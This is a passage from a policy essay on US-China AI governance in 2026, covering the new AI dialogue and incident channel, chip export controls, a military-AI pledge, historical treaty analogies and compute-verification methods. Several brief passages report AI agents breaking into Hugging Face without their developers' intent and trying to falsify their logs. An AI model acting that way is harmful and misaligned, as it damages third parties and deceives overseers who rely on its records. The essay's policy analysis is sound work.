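Suppose the American lead is eight months. If American developers work at three-quarters of their normal speed while Chinese developers continue at full speed, the lead shrinks by three months a year and disappears after 32 months. A larger lead would allow a longer or deeper slowdown, so Amodei wants democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible", partly by restricting chip exports.

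Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, doubts in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that the American lead will ever feel large enough for the US to slow down. Several people in Washington told Qian that a bigger lead would make them more comfortable with slowing down, but none could say how big it had to be. Chinese models had consistently trailed American ones in tests over the previous year, yet commentators kept saying that China was catching up, often judging by its ambitions or its success in other industries. If Qian is right, widening the lead will not produce a slowdown unless American officials first say what lead would be enough.

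Trump's stated reasons are about money and winning. He told a reporter that he was open to "reasonable" regulation but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). He also said that "whoever wins SI wins", where SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's name for all AI. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Chinese models were behind the AI-based attacks the United States was seeing, and that the best protection was for American laboratories to stay ahead.

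A leader who believes that the winner takes everything puts a high value on racing while the other side holds back. In the simple example of two states deciding whether to race, this belief turns a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. Assurances from the other side no longer help, because the leader would race even if he believed them. Trump has also said that he and Xi Jinping both want "moderate regulations for safety purposes", so he may see some risks as separate from the race.

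Chinese officials have said less in public about the pace of development than about American restrictions. In November an editorial in the state newspaper China Daily, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), called for cooperation first and competition within limits. It accused the United States of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports to China. Asia Times reports that Chinese commentators argue further restrictions will only make Chinese companies more self-sufficient. A joint slowdown would also put Beijing at a disadvantage by keeping China in second place, much as a freeze on nuclear weapons in 1946 would have left the Soviet Union without a bomb.

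### One agreement, two names

The two governments had little earlier cooperation on AI to build on. American and Chinese officials held one meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but never arranged a second. That November Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The pledge was neither binding nor verifiable. It required no change in American nuclear policy, which already required a human in such decisions, and there was no sign that China planned to hand them to a machine.

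The US and China resumed talks on AI in September 2026 during a round of trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the talks. A few days later Trump received Xi in Washington, and each government published its own account of what the leaders had agreed. The American wording below comes from Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), and the Chinese wording is as quoted in The Straits Times.

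| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-US AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Channel | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |

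The texts are almost identical except for the name. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", but the Chinese ministry kept "AI". The difference is mostly a matter of taste, since the Trump administration also uses "super intelligence" for ordinary AI. It could matter if officials had to decide whether an event qualified, because researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability, and no incident so far has involved one.

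Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The article reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued its new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) reports that some analysts thought the AI channel might prove the most important result of the visit, ahead of an extended truce on tariffs.

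Bessent gave the fullest American explanation of the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said it should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command.

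An exchange of testing methods could eventually lead to common standards, the second level on the scale. Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the US and China should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. For now, neither government has promised to apply the other's methods.

### What counts as an incident, and who answers?

Neither government's published wording defines an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asks whether the term covers a stolen model, a break-in by an AI system or a market crash. Bessent spoke of "serious" incidents, which implies a threshold, but neither government has said what it is.

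Experts who spoke to VOA suggested different thresholds:

- Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, would expect a notification when an AI agent gets into websites or other online systems in either country without permission.
- Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.
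- Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. If an incident affected the control of nuclear weapons, she thinks it should quickly reach both leaders.

Triolo's threshold would probably have covered the breach of the Australian portal if the portal had been Chinese. Chan's threshold might not have covered it unless someone suffered serious harm. A low threshold, like closer disease surveillance, gives earlier warning but more false alarms.

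The governments also have not said publicly who will answer messages on the channel. Triolo thinks the channel needs technical staff, perhaps from existing AI safety institutes. The 1963 hotline connected two leaders who could each order their own forces to stop, but an official who answers a message about an AI agent may not know which company runs the agent.

This is why reporting within each country matters. OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its agents had probably carried out an attack that ended on 13 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Even a perfect direct line between Washington and Beijing would have carried no useful information from OpenAI during that week. Triolo says both governments first need systems that require large AI companies to report serious incidents to them.

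Existing rules on reporting incidents only partly cover AI. Since January 2026 California has required the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, normally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law defines these incidents mainly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk, so it might not cover a break-in that hurts nobody. China requires companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, but it wrote those rules for attacks on computer networks rather than for AI systems that misbehave.

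A message also has to be believable. Suppose American officials find an AI agent inside a power company's network and think there is a 30 per cent chance that China sent it deliberately. China calls to say it was an accident. If China would make that call after 90 per cent of real accidents, but also to cover up 60 per cent of deliberate attacks, the officials' estimate should fall only to 22 per cent. If China also sends technical evidence that it could produce after only 10 per cent of deliberate attacks, their estimate should fall below 5 per cent.

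Logs alone may not be reliable enough, because the agents at Hugging Face tried to falsify theirs. Better evidence might include details of the model and how its developer monitors it, which the developer and its government would want to keep secret. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects such information. Inspectors of missiles and laboratories faced a similar problem.

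The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents also let each government decide what was worth reporting, so a reporting channel can be useful even if the agreement behind it is vague. But a government could usually tell when one of its own missiles was missing. The International Health Regulations are a closer precedent for AI, because a state has to learn of an outbreak from its own hospitals before it can report it, and reporting may embarrass the state or reduce its trade.

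### The chip rule of 16 November

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia, the leading designer of these chips, responded with slightly weaker versions that stayed within the limits, and the government tightened the rules a year later. In December 2025 Trump loosened them by allowing licensed sales of the H200, which is powerful but no longer Nvidia's best chip. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said in November 2026 that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy, and that Chinese companies were ordering few of them as they tried to develop their own.

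Chinese companies could also rent computing power from data centres in other countries without buying any chips. On 16 November, three days before Trump was due to meet Xi again, the US Commerce Department restricted this remote access. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected (Global Times, 2026).

The controls are hard to enforce because chips are small and pass through many companies. American officials are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company, helped send restricted chips to China. Its Malaysian affiliate bought an estimated $4.8 billion of Nvidia hardware between mid-2024 and 2026. Frankel, in *Speak Loudly, Carry a Small Stick*, argues that Trump treats China mainly as a business partner and puts deals ahead of security. Trump's government issued the November rule just before a summit, which is some evidence against this view. Frankel would reply that such pressure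 rarely lasts more than a few weeks.

American export controls are the only measure discussed here that directly limits how much computing power a country can get for AI, but they restrict only China and are not coordination between the two countries. If they work, they lengthen the American lead, which gives American developers more room to slow down. They also give Beijing a reason to suspect that American talk of shared risk is a way to keep China behind. In principle, the United States could relax the controls in return for limits it could verify, but neither country has publicly proposed such a trade.

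### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met on 19 November in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC that they had reached an agreement on military AI. He described it in three ways during one interview:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

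The first version is much stricter than the others. It would apply even to a ship's defences choosing which incoming missile to shoot down first, where a human may be too slow. Under the third, a commander could approve an operation and then leave AI to choose every target. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* also raises the question of whether approving a whole operation would be enough or a human would have to confirm each strike.

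The agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account, Xi said both countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This is compatible with what Bessent said, but it does not mention armed forces. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without listing them. It is therefore unclear whether the leaders agreed on a rule or simply found that they held similar opinions.

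If the US-China agreement to keep humans in charge of military AI is a rule, it commits both governments to a limit, so it goes further than the incident channel. But it isn't binding, and neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. Satellite photos of a drone can't show whether a person or a program chose its target, and the software could be changed within minutes of an inspector leaving.

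A human might be involved and still decide very little. A commander who has to approve 80 recommended targets in an hour has 45 seconds for each. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine. He said the Chinese military wants AI so that it can decide faster than its opponents. The United States has similar ambitions. At the end of September its defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

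The pledge covers more than the Biden-Xi statement of 2024, which applied only to nuclear weapons, so it will be harder to keep. Neither country had much to gain from letting AI launch nuclear missiles, but both expect faster decisions to give them an advantage in a conventional war.

### The missing November round

UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported on 21 November that the US and Chinese governments had confirmed the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the round had taken place.

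Other talks between the two countries went ahead on schedule. The joint Board of Trade met by video on 13 November, and its working group on agriculture met in Beijing in the last week of November, according to El Balad's *الصين والولايات المتحدة تعقدان الاجتماع الأول لمجموعة العمل الزراعي*. China's commerce ministry publicised the agriculture meeting, so its silence about AI is a little surprising. The AI officials may have met quietly, or they may have postponed the round because of the chip rule or because their leaders planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida in mid-December. A short delay would not mean much, but a longer one is worth watching for because the 2024 Geneva talks lapsed without either government formally ending them.

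Bessent and He Lifeng meet often and have authority from their leaders, which helped them agree quickly. But they hold the AI dialogue inside the trade talks, so a quarrel over tariffs or chips could interrupt it too. The American and Soviet navies continued their annual reviews after the invasion of Afghanistan partly because those meetings had a narrow purpose and their own staff.

### A useful start, or no restraint at all?

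Supporters of the channel do not claim that it slows AI development. LaRoche calls an AI hotline "a step in the right direction" because it would help two governments communicate about an intrusion that neither had ordered. Sisson expected no breakthrough in November but thought even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the most realistic goal is for each side to explain which risks it sees and what it can do about them at home.

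Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the US and China can agree on. China is behind but near enough to believe it can catch up, which makes it reluctant to accept limits. He still sees value in the dialogue as a way to build confidence. Chan told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

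People who think the danger is close consider this far too little. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that humanity could lose control of superintelligence. VOA reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared it and called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. None of the steps taken since 2023 would stop a developer in either country from training a more dangerous model. Both governments can still point to the talks when asked what they are doing about the risk, as a British minister once took comfort from the existence of a pandemic readiness board.

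The case for the channel is stronger than that for the summit declarations, because the channel could prevent a specific kind of harm even if the race continues. An American official who learns within an hour that a Chinese company has lost control of an agent may decide not to retaliate. For this to work, each government must first learn of such accidents from its own companies. Either government could require these reports without waiting for the other, and doing so would be better evidence that it takes the channel seriously than another meeting between the two presidents.

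## Whether the historical cases apply to AI

In June 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested that a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could oversee advanced AI. Others have proposed AI versions of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Financial Stability Board. These proposals depend on AI being enough like uranium or banking for the same kind of arrangement to work.

### What people borrow from history

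*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. The writers regularly concede much the same differences that Zaidi and Dafoe listed, such as the leading role of private companies in AI. Hatz thinks the comparison is useful anyway, because writers often use it for purposes that don't need a close match. They borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn from failures such as the American Baruch plan of 1946, and cite the same plan to show that governments sometimes consider drastic ideas. But a government that wants to copy an institution does need a close match.

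In the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering to see when those precedents would apply. Nuclear-style control would suit AI that could do widespread harm, costs a great deal to build and depends on physical things that inspectors can monitor. If people could build dangerous AI cheaply on ordinary computers, governments would face the same problem they had with encryption software, when American export controls failed to stop the algorithms from spreading. Vermeer thinks governments would then do better to rely on scientists' shared norms, as they did with genetic engineering.

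In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) at Chatham House, a British policy institute, argue that rivalry between the United States and China makes binding rules close to impossible until a crisis makes inaction unacceptable.

Three existing arrangements have inspired proposals for AI:

| Existing arrangement | Proposed AI version | Weakness of the original |
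|---|---|---|
| IAEA | An agency that sets safety standards and inspects compliance | It missed Iraq's secret programme before 1991 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | "NPT+": a few states keep the most advanced AI, accept rules on its use and share the benefits | It divides countries into those that may have the technology and those that may not |
| Financial Stability Board | A board of officials that watches for dangers and coordinates national rules | It has no legal powers |

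According to a study that Hatz cites, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other and both wanted to stop the spread of the bomb. A similar treaty on AI would probably first need a comparable understanding between Washington and Beijing. Wilkinson and colleagues make a smaller proposal, to extend the Financial Stability Board's existing crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI. The board could do this without a new treaty, but the arrangements would cover only one kind of AI disaster.

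### Chips in the place of uranium

An international agency for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would need something to count. The usual candidate is compute, the computing power used to train or run a model, because it comes from specialised chips in large data centres.

| | Bomb-grade uranium | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Amount needed | About 25 kg for a bomb | Thousands of chips for months, for the largest models |
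| Does that amount change? | Very little, because physics sets it | It falls as training methods improve |
| How outsiders can find it | Radiation at close range, and large enrichment plants | Large cooling systems and heavy power use, but no radiation |
| What it produces | A bomb, which someone has to move | A trained model, which anyone who has the file can copy |

The best argument for applying the historical cases to AI is that very few companies can make the advanced chips it needs. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory that goes with them, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that governments could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and could halt production if tracking failed. The paper assesses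 only technical feasibility. Political agreement would be harder, because most of these companies are in the United States or in places that depend on it for protection. China would have to let its rival's partners count its chips, and it is already trying to make its own advanced chips.

Chips that companies have already sold are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners. The other 4.5 million belong to smaller or unknown owners and to owners in China. Most of these are probably in ordinary commercial use, but a secret site with 10,000 chips would need only one in 450 of them. An agreement would therefore have to start with each country declaring its data centres, and China might object to revealing them first, as the Soviet Union objected to revealing its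 uranium in 1946.

### What inspectors could learn from a data centre

Inspectors would have to check that known data centres do only what their operators declare, and that nobody has a secret one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to do this. Three use technology: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on protected whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying.

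The method that uses power sensors would work roughly like this:

1. The operator declares every large job that its chips have run.
2. Inspectors rerun parts of some jobs on computers that both sides trust, and check that they get the same results.
3. They add up how much computing all the declared jobs needed.
4. They compare that total with an estimate from the power sensors. A gap suggests that the chips also did something the operator did not declare.

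The comparison in step 4 is only as accurate as the estimate. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* (2026), a preprint from November, treats the precision of such estimates as an open question and derives an upper limit on the hidden computing that a set of power readings allows. Suppose a data centre uses 100 megawatts, enough for about 100,000 chips, and inspectors can estimate its power use only to within 5 per cent. The operator could then hide the work of 5,000 chips. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is realistic for Nvidia's H100, they could do about 6 × 10²⁵ operations in a year. With the same percentage error, the operator of a larger site could hide more computing, so the biggest data centres need the most precise checks.

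Some simpler methods already exist. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates joint monitoring of data centre entrances as highly feasible within two years. Inspectors would try to stop anyone secretly removing chips, much as American inspectors outside the Votkinsk factory looked for banned missiles. But someone could still send a trained model out over the network, so inspectors would also have to monitor network traffic.

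None of these methods would show whether a model is dangerous. As Baker and colleagues point out, proof that a developer stayed below a limit on the number of operations doesn't show that the limit was low enough. Inspectors could learn more by testing the model itself, but more thorough inspection exposes more secrets, and Wilkinson and colleagues say that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model files. Devices that analyse the data and report only whether the operator complied could reduce this problem, as covers over warheads did under New START. Many of these devices do not exist yet, or nobody has tested them against a determined cheat. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, though they depend on someone willing to talk.

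The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require operators to switch off any chips that inspectors cannot adequately check. This is technically simple, since inspectors can easily see that a building has no power. But it would be very expensive for companies that use the same chips to serve customers, and a government that expected many shutdowns would have less reason to sign.

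### A limit that has to keep falling

Training methods improve, so developers can reach the same capability with less computing each year. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ training operations today. The table shows what it would take in two years if efficiency improved threefold or sixfold each year, assuming the same type of chip as in the power example.

| | Today | In two years, at 3 times a year | In two years, at 6 times a year |
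|---|---|---|---|
| Operations needed | 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Chips needed to finish in 290 days | 10,000 | 1,100 | 280 |
| Power needed | 10 MW | 1.1 MW | 0.3 MW |

Satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. In their example, a secret site that satellites could just about find today would, within two years, need only the space of an ordinary commercial building. They therefore expect searches for hidden sites to fail before efforts to track new chips or monitor known data centres do.

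A fixed limit on training would also become outdated, since a developer could build a much more capable model while staying under 10²⁶ operations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that experts regularly lower the limit, using a broad set of tests. The limit would fall when a new model matched an older one's scores with less computing. But each reduction would bring more organisations under inspection. If the limit fell sixfold each year, inspectors would have to cover sites as small as one thirty-sixth of the original size after two years.

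The efficiency problem is less serious if the leading developers keep advancing. A small secret site would then reach today's capability two years after they did, and governments might have used the time to prepare defences. The problem is more serious during a joint pause, when a secret project could overtake everyone else. A pause might also slow the improvement in methods, because researchers need computing power to test new ideas, but nobody knows by how much.

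Uranium controls don't have this problem, because the amount of uranium needed for a bomb barely changes. Uranium also has no equivalent of a published model. Once a developer releases a trained model, people can run it with far less computing than it took to train, and controls on large data centres will not stop them. The nuclear comparison is therefore most useful for the next few training runs at the largest sites, and gets weaker with time.

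### Why banking is a closer match

AI companies sell products to millions of customers and compete for investors, whereas nuclear weapons had no consumer market. A limit on AI would therefore cost money that voters, shareholders and finance ministers would miss. In this respect AI is more like mortgage lending before 2007, which made many people richer while the risk of a financial crisis grew.

Private companies also have far more money and expertise than the officials who oversee them. Wilkinson and colleagues report that in late 2025 analysts expected the largest cloud companies to invest $527 billion in 2026. Four companies later raised their plans to about $725 billion, according to Tom's Hardware. Britain gave its AI safety institute £100 million for its first two years. These figures exaggerate the imbalance, because an institute that tests models doesn't need to build data centres,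 but it must compete with the companies for the same engineers. It also relies on them for access to unreleased models, much as bank supervisors rely on figures from banks' own risk models.

International bank rules may therefore be a better guide than missile treaties to how AI rules would work in practice. National regulators would apply common standards, companies would lobby to weaken them, and governments would delay when a rival delayed. The Financial Stability Board's annual list of important banks could transfer to AI. Banks whose scores pass a set threshold automatically face closer supervision and higher capital requirements, so officials do not have to decide each time whether to act. A similar list of AI developers could trigger testing or reporting duties.

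The match is still imperfect. Bank supervisors can measure capital, but AI has no comparable number. Governments are also strict with banks partly to protect their own taxpayers. Unlike mortgages, AI has a military use, so defence ministries will have a say in any rule. They may care more about a rival's progress than about a company's profits.

### Negotiations take years, and AI changes in months

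METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of task that a model can complete half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. Later estimates of the doubling time by Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute were about four months.

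The table compares these rates with three sets of talks. The last column ranges from a doubling every six and a half months to one every three months.

| Agreement | Start of talks | Agreement reached | Months | Doublings at 4 months each | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | November 1981 | December 1987 | 72 | 18 | 11–24 |
| Basel III | November 2008 | September 2010 | 22 | 5.5 | 3–7 |
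| Pandemic Agreement | December 2021 | May 2025 | 42 | 10.5 | 6–14 |

The start dates are partly a matter of choice. The Basel III figure starts from the first G20 leaders' summit. The INF talks stopped for more than a year, and counting only from their resumption in March 1985 gives 33 months, or about eight doublings. The Pandemic Agreement still isn't open for signature, so 42 months understates how long it is taking.

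Even the Basel III negotiations, the fastest of the three, took long enough that the length of task AI can complete would have grown from one hour to 45 hours, or to about 10 hours at the slowest rate. Negotiators would start with one kind of system in mind and finish when a very different one was on sale. This happened on a smaller scale with the 1972 missile limits, which did not cover warheads.

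These numbers do not mean that AI becomes twice as dangerous every four months, because METR's tasks are mostly in software and similar technical work. METR also considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The trend cannot be assumed to continue for 18 more doublings, which would multiply task length by about 260,000.

Governments can also agree much faster on narrower matters. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the 1963 hotline about six months after the United States proposed it. A reporting agreement like that stays current as models improve, but a numerical limit becomes outdated unless someone can change it quickly. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission revise the law's computing thresholds without a full vote in Parliament, as Al Ramiah and colleagues note. An international agreement could give a technical committee similar powers, but China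 and the United States would both have to trust the committee.

### Experts agreed about the bomb

It was clear by the end of 1945 what an atomic bomb would do to a city, whereas researchers still disagree about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. In late 2023 Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10 per cent or more.

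This disagreement affects what governments should do. In the forum post's example of an AI race, 10 per cent was also the point at which mutual restraint became stable. About half of the researchers would therefore tell a government that it has reason to hold back if its rival does, and the other half would tell it to race.

Agreement among experts restrained early research in genetic engineering. In 1974 scientists working with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, called for a voluntary halt to some of their experiments. Vermeer reports that researchers everywhere observed it. The next year about 140 people, including five Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules for resuming the work. An open letter in 2023 asked AI developers for a similar pause, but companies ignored it, even though some of their leaders had signed. The DNA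 researchers were a small group with a narrow technical question and little money at stake. When scientists debated editing human embryos decades later, the group was larger, the questions were ethical as well as technical, and they could not agree on a moratorium.

But agreement about the bomb's effects did not settle policy, because American officials still disagreed about how soon the Soviet Union would have the bomb. Similarly, the banks in the mortgage case knew what a fall in house prices would do but thought a fall was unlikely.

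In 2024, Vermeer wrote that accounts of AI catastrophe were less detailed than accounts of nuclear war. AI agents have since broken into Hugging Face. The attack has made it harder to deny that agents can do serious things their developers did not intend, but it does not show how likely a catastrophe is.

### Most warnings do not come before a disaster

Covid-19 and the 2008 crisis are famous because they became disasters. Studying famous disasters will make governments look worse at responding to warnings than they are, because warnings that proved false, or that governments acted on in time, are easier to forget.

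Suppose experts give 100 serious warnings, and 20 of them are about dangers that will cause a disaster if ignored. Governments cannot tell which 20, and they act successfully on half of all warnings.

| | Real danger | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Government acts | 10 (disaster prevented) | 40 (money wasted) |
| Government ignores the warning | 10 (disaster) | 40 (nothing happens) |

A historian who studies only the ten disasters will find that governments ignored the warning every time, although they ignored just half of all warnings. The historian will also miss the 40 cases in which ignoring the warning did no harm.

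The 1976 swine flu campaign is one case of a government acting on a false alarm. Early that year a new influenza virus infected about 230 soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one. Some experts feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and in March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. More than 40 million people received the vaccine between October and December. The virus never spread beyond the base. The vaccine caused about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, for every 100,000 people vaccinated, and the government stopped the campaign.

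The political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg reviewed the swine flu vaccination campaign in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978). Their main criticism was that officials decided at the same time to make the vaccine and to use it, with no plan to reconsider if the virus failed to spread. They did not blame officials for taking the virus seriously, but the government could have made the vaccine, stored it and waited. The distinction between preparing and acting also applies to AI, because drafting a treaty or testing inspection equipment costs little if the alarm is false, while halting development could cost a great deal.

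Hindsight also makes old warnings look clearer than they were. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described little-known historical events and told some readers how each had ended. Those readers thought the real outcome had been more likely beforehand than the other readers did. In 2005, a bank gave a housing-market "meltdown" a 5 per cent probability. That now looks like foresight, but it would probably have been forgotten if house prices had merely stopped rising.

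These problems weaken the argument that governments should heed warnings about AI because they were wrong to ignore earlier warnings. Vermeer repeats a colleague's remark that "half the lessons from history are wrong, but we don't know which half". The problems do not show that the warnings about AI are false.

### When a warning shot leads to rules

Wilkinson and colleagues compare the responses to the 2008 financial crisis, Covid-19 and WannaCry, malicious software that locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in May 2017. Microsoft had published a fix two months earlier, but the attack still cost Britain's health service £92 million. A researcher stopped the spread by buying an internet address. Britain reorganised its handling of cyber emergencies afterwards, but few international rules followed because no institution had the authority to write them.

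They conclude from these cases that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules when its cause is clear, it hurts all the major powers about equally, experts in the field already have authority, and a suitable institution exists. They think the 2008 financial crisis met these conditions and Covid-19 did not, because governments argued about the virus's origin and the WHO was weak.

With three cases, almost any difference between them could explain the results. Hindsight also makes it easy to call an institution too weak. The World Health Organization had more legal authority over outbreaks before 2020 than the Basel Committee had over banks before 2008.

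Nuclear accidents allow a better comparison, because the IAEA existed throughout.

| Accident | Harm to other countries | International result |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, United States, 1979 | Almost none | No treaty |
| Chernobyl, Soviet Union, 1986 | Radioactive fallout across Europe | Two treaties, on early warning and assistance, within five months |
| Fukushima, Japan, 2011 | Little | A voluntary action plan |

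An existing institution was clearly not enough to produce a treaty. Harm across borders seems to have mattered more, along with the Soviet Union's attempt to hide the Chernobyl accident, which showed other countries what rule was missing. The treaties probably came so quickly because the IAEA had experts whom both sides in the Cold War accepted. But these treaties dealt with reporting and help after an accident, and a treaty on the safety of nuclear power stations took until 1994.

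The AI incidents of 2026 fit this pattern fairly well. The attack on Hugging Face involved two American companies, and the breach in Australia crossed a border but did little visible damage. The United States and China have since agreed on an incident channel but accepted no limits on AI development.

The history supports the view that preparation affects how fast and how well governments act in a crisis, but not whether they act. This is a weaker version of a claim often made by people who doubt that a crisis will bring good rules, which is that the outcome depends on preparation. The US-Soviet hotline was an old idea by the time the Cuban missile crisis made leaders want one. A plan to phase out certain refrigerant gases had been in draft for years before governments agreed in 2016 to add it to the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Without a draft, they would have had to negotiate the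 details while political interest lasted, as they are still doing with the Pandemic Agreement.

For AI, Wilkinson and colleagues recommend treaty drafts with a fixed core and parts that negotiators can adapt to the crisis, agreed danger levels that trigger a response, and a formal emergency role for AI safety institutes. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes for inspection equipment, with experts hired to try to defeat it. These tests take time, so a government that waits for a crisis to start them may have to choose between an agreement it cannot check and no agreement.
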